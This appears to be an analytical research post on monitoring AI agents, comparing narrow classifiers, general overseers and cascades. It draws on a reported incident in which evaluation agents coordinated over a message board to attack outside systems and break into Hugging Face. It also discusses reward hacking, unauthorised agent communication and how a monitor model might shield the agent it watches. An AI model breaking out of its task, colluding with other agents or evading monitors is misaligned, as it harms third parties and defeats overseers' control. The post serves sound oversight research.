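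A monitor of the model's written reasoning would have been best placed to make that distinction, but none was running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the system it now uses for this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The physicist Barak Shoshany had cited the incident as proof that monitoring doesn't work, and Henry replies that this kind of monitoring had not been tried. The June and July alerts show that other kinds had, so the incident is evidence against relying on network alarms and the judgement of on-call staff. It provides little evidence about how well monitoring written reasoning works.

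OpenAI's statement about what would have happened also deserves some caution. After the incident, the company searched its records with a monitor it had improved specifically to find this kind of behaviour, using what it had learned from the investigation. Any monitor tuned this way should do well on the incident it was tuned to find. The alert would also have gone to people, who had already failed to act on one alarm.

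### Running other safeguards on the same transcripts

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how other safeguards would have performed. The report is useful for comparing narrow and broad monitors because OpenAI considered both in the same setting.

The narrow safeguard is a set of systems that block dangerous cybersecurity work for ordinary customers. Tests suggested that these systems would have flagged the agents' answers in the ExploitGym evaluation as unsafe. But ExploitGym requires agents to exploit software, so the systems would have ruined the test, just as Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have ruined Anthropic's security exercises. OpenAI needed a monitor that allowed attacks on the assigned target and flagged attacks on anything else.

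The broader safeguard is Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. Catching most of them is good enough when an incident takes many steps, as with the more complex sandbox escapes in UK AISI's tests, because the agent has to get every step past the reviewer. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged, so we can't tell whether the staff could have kept up with its alarms.

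A replay also doesn't show how the agents would have reacted if the reviewer had blocked their first attempt. They might have given up or tried something less conspicuous. These agents were unusually persistent. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

This suggests another first stage that needs little compute. An operator could forward transcripts based on the circumstances, such as a task that nobody has solved or an unusually long run, even if the agent's behaviour looks normal. In the incident, agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning they did. OpenAI identified both patterns only afterwards, but long runs on possibly unsolvable tasks are easy to recognise in advance, and an agent doesn't change which task it has by disguising its behaviour.

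A monitor that read each transcript separately might still have missed part of the danger, because the agents divided the work. Some looked for passwords, others looked for software flaws, and others coordinated. A monitor that saw only one agent's work would have had less evidence than one that also read the message board.

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that work independently. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* applies this to each stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

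Prevention can greatly reduce danger but make monitoring harder, because a larger share of alarms will be false. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's usual instructions and software for customers cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. If a similar measure reduced the dangerous transcripts in the earlier example from 100 per million to one, the overseer would still raise about 10,000 false alarms per million transcripts, but on average less than one real alarm. The people reading the alarms would then have even more reason to expect each one to be false.

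### Which hazards get their own detector

Developers who run both designs still have to decide which hazards to cover with a narrow monitor. Anthropic has specialist classifiers for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI has systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

These hazards share some features that favour specialist monitors. A single missed case could do enormous damage, and a warning may be too late once the user has the answer, so the monitor has to be fast enough to block the answer first. Experts can also describe the warning signs, as the NNSA did for nuclear weapons.

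A specialist monitor can be worth adding even for a very rare hazard if the potential damage is large enough. Suppose a specialist would raise detection from 65% to 80%. If a hazard occurs 100 times per million transcripts and does one unit of damage each time, the specialist prevents another 15 units per million transcripts. If the hazard occurs once per million but does 1,000 units of damage, the specialist prevents another 150. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would favour a specialist for the common hazard because a much larger share of its alarms would be real.

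Each case of reward hacking usually does little harm, but cheating is common enough to justify a specialised monitor. Developers can collect plenty of examples, and they can't afford to have a large model investigate every case. Goodfire's probes use little enough compute to run in real time.

Specialist monitors are harder to build for behaviour that is acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, OpenAI trains agents to communicate, so a detector for messages between agents would flag a lot of normal work. A general overseer can check whether the agents were supposed to be working together.

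A narrower category can reveal a change that a broad one hides. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that led to the incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data that the agents weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

These findings suggest using a general overseer to search for problems that nobody has named, then building a narrow monitor that is cheap to run for each problem once people understand it well enough to define it. Sheahan's judges do the first half of this by grouping the failures they find into common themes. The weakness is that a narrow monitor is always built after the problem has appeared. OpenAI began measuring serious unauthorised communication only after agents had used it to break into another company.

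### Claims that outside evaluators can test

A developer that reports on its own monitors has an interest in the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims. In a November 2026 post, monika_j and Hobbhahn apply this idea to monitoring and set out six claims. The first three are that monitors run in every setting where the developer uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, and that the monitors are trusted. A rogue internal deployment is, roughly, a model running on the developer's computers but outside the developer's control.

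These three claims put different demands on each design:

| Claim | Many narrow monitors | One general overseer | A cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors run everywhere | With 20 monitors and 50 settings, there are 1,000 connections to check | There are 50 connections to check | Every stage and every handover between stages needs checking |
| They would detect a rogue deployment | Some monitor must cover the form it takes | The overseer must recognise it among all other traffic | The first stage must also forward it |
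| They are trusted | One bad monitor exposes mainly its own hazard | One bad model exposes everything | One bad early stage can keep cases from all the later ones |

The first claim is only about where monitors run, which is one part of coverage as defined earlier. Monitors could run in every setting and still not be designed to detect a new hazard. The claim's wording also matters, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and a developer might not count a test as internal use. An evaluator would need to settle whether tests count before checking anything.

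Testing the second claim requires realistic attempts at a rogue deployment. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the monitors would catch at least 90% of similar attempts, and about 300 to be equally confident that they would catch at least 99%. In a cascade, each attempt has to enter at the first stage, because sending it straight to the overseer would skip the stage most likely to miss it.

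Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a general overseer may share the flaws of the agent it watches. A simple probe can be wrong, but it can't plan to protect the agent. In a cascade, a reviewing model trying to protect the agent would only have to call the transcript harmless, and no later stage would see it. Sending a random sample of transcripts to a different model, or to people, would give the developer some chance of catching this.

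Tests of this kind have started. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would spend four months inside OpenAI. One of its tasks is to find out whether reasoning about subverting the company's controls would be detectable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, another evaluation organisation, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour, including failures the company's monitors may have missed. This is close to the audit a cascade needs, because METR can choose what to search for and isn't limited to cases the monitors forwarded.

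Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluations but argues that they fall short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. To assess a claim about detection, readers would need to know at least how many attempts the evaluators made, how they chose them, and how many false alarms the monitors raised at the same settings.
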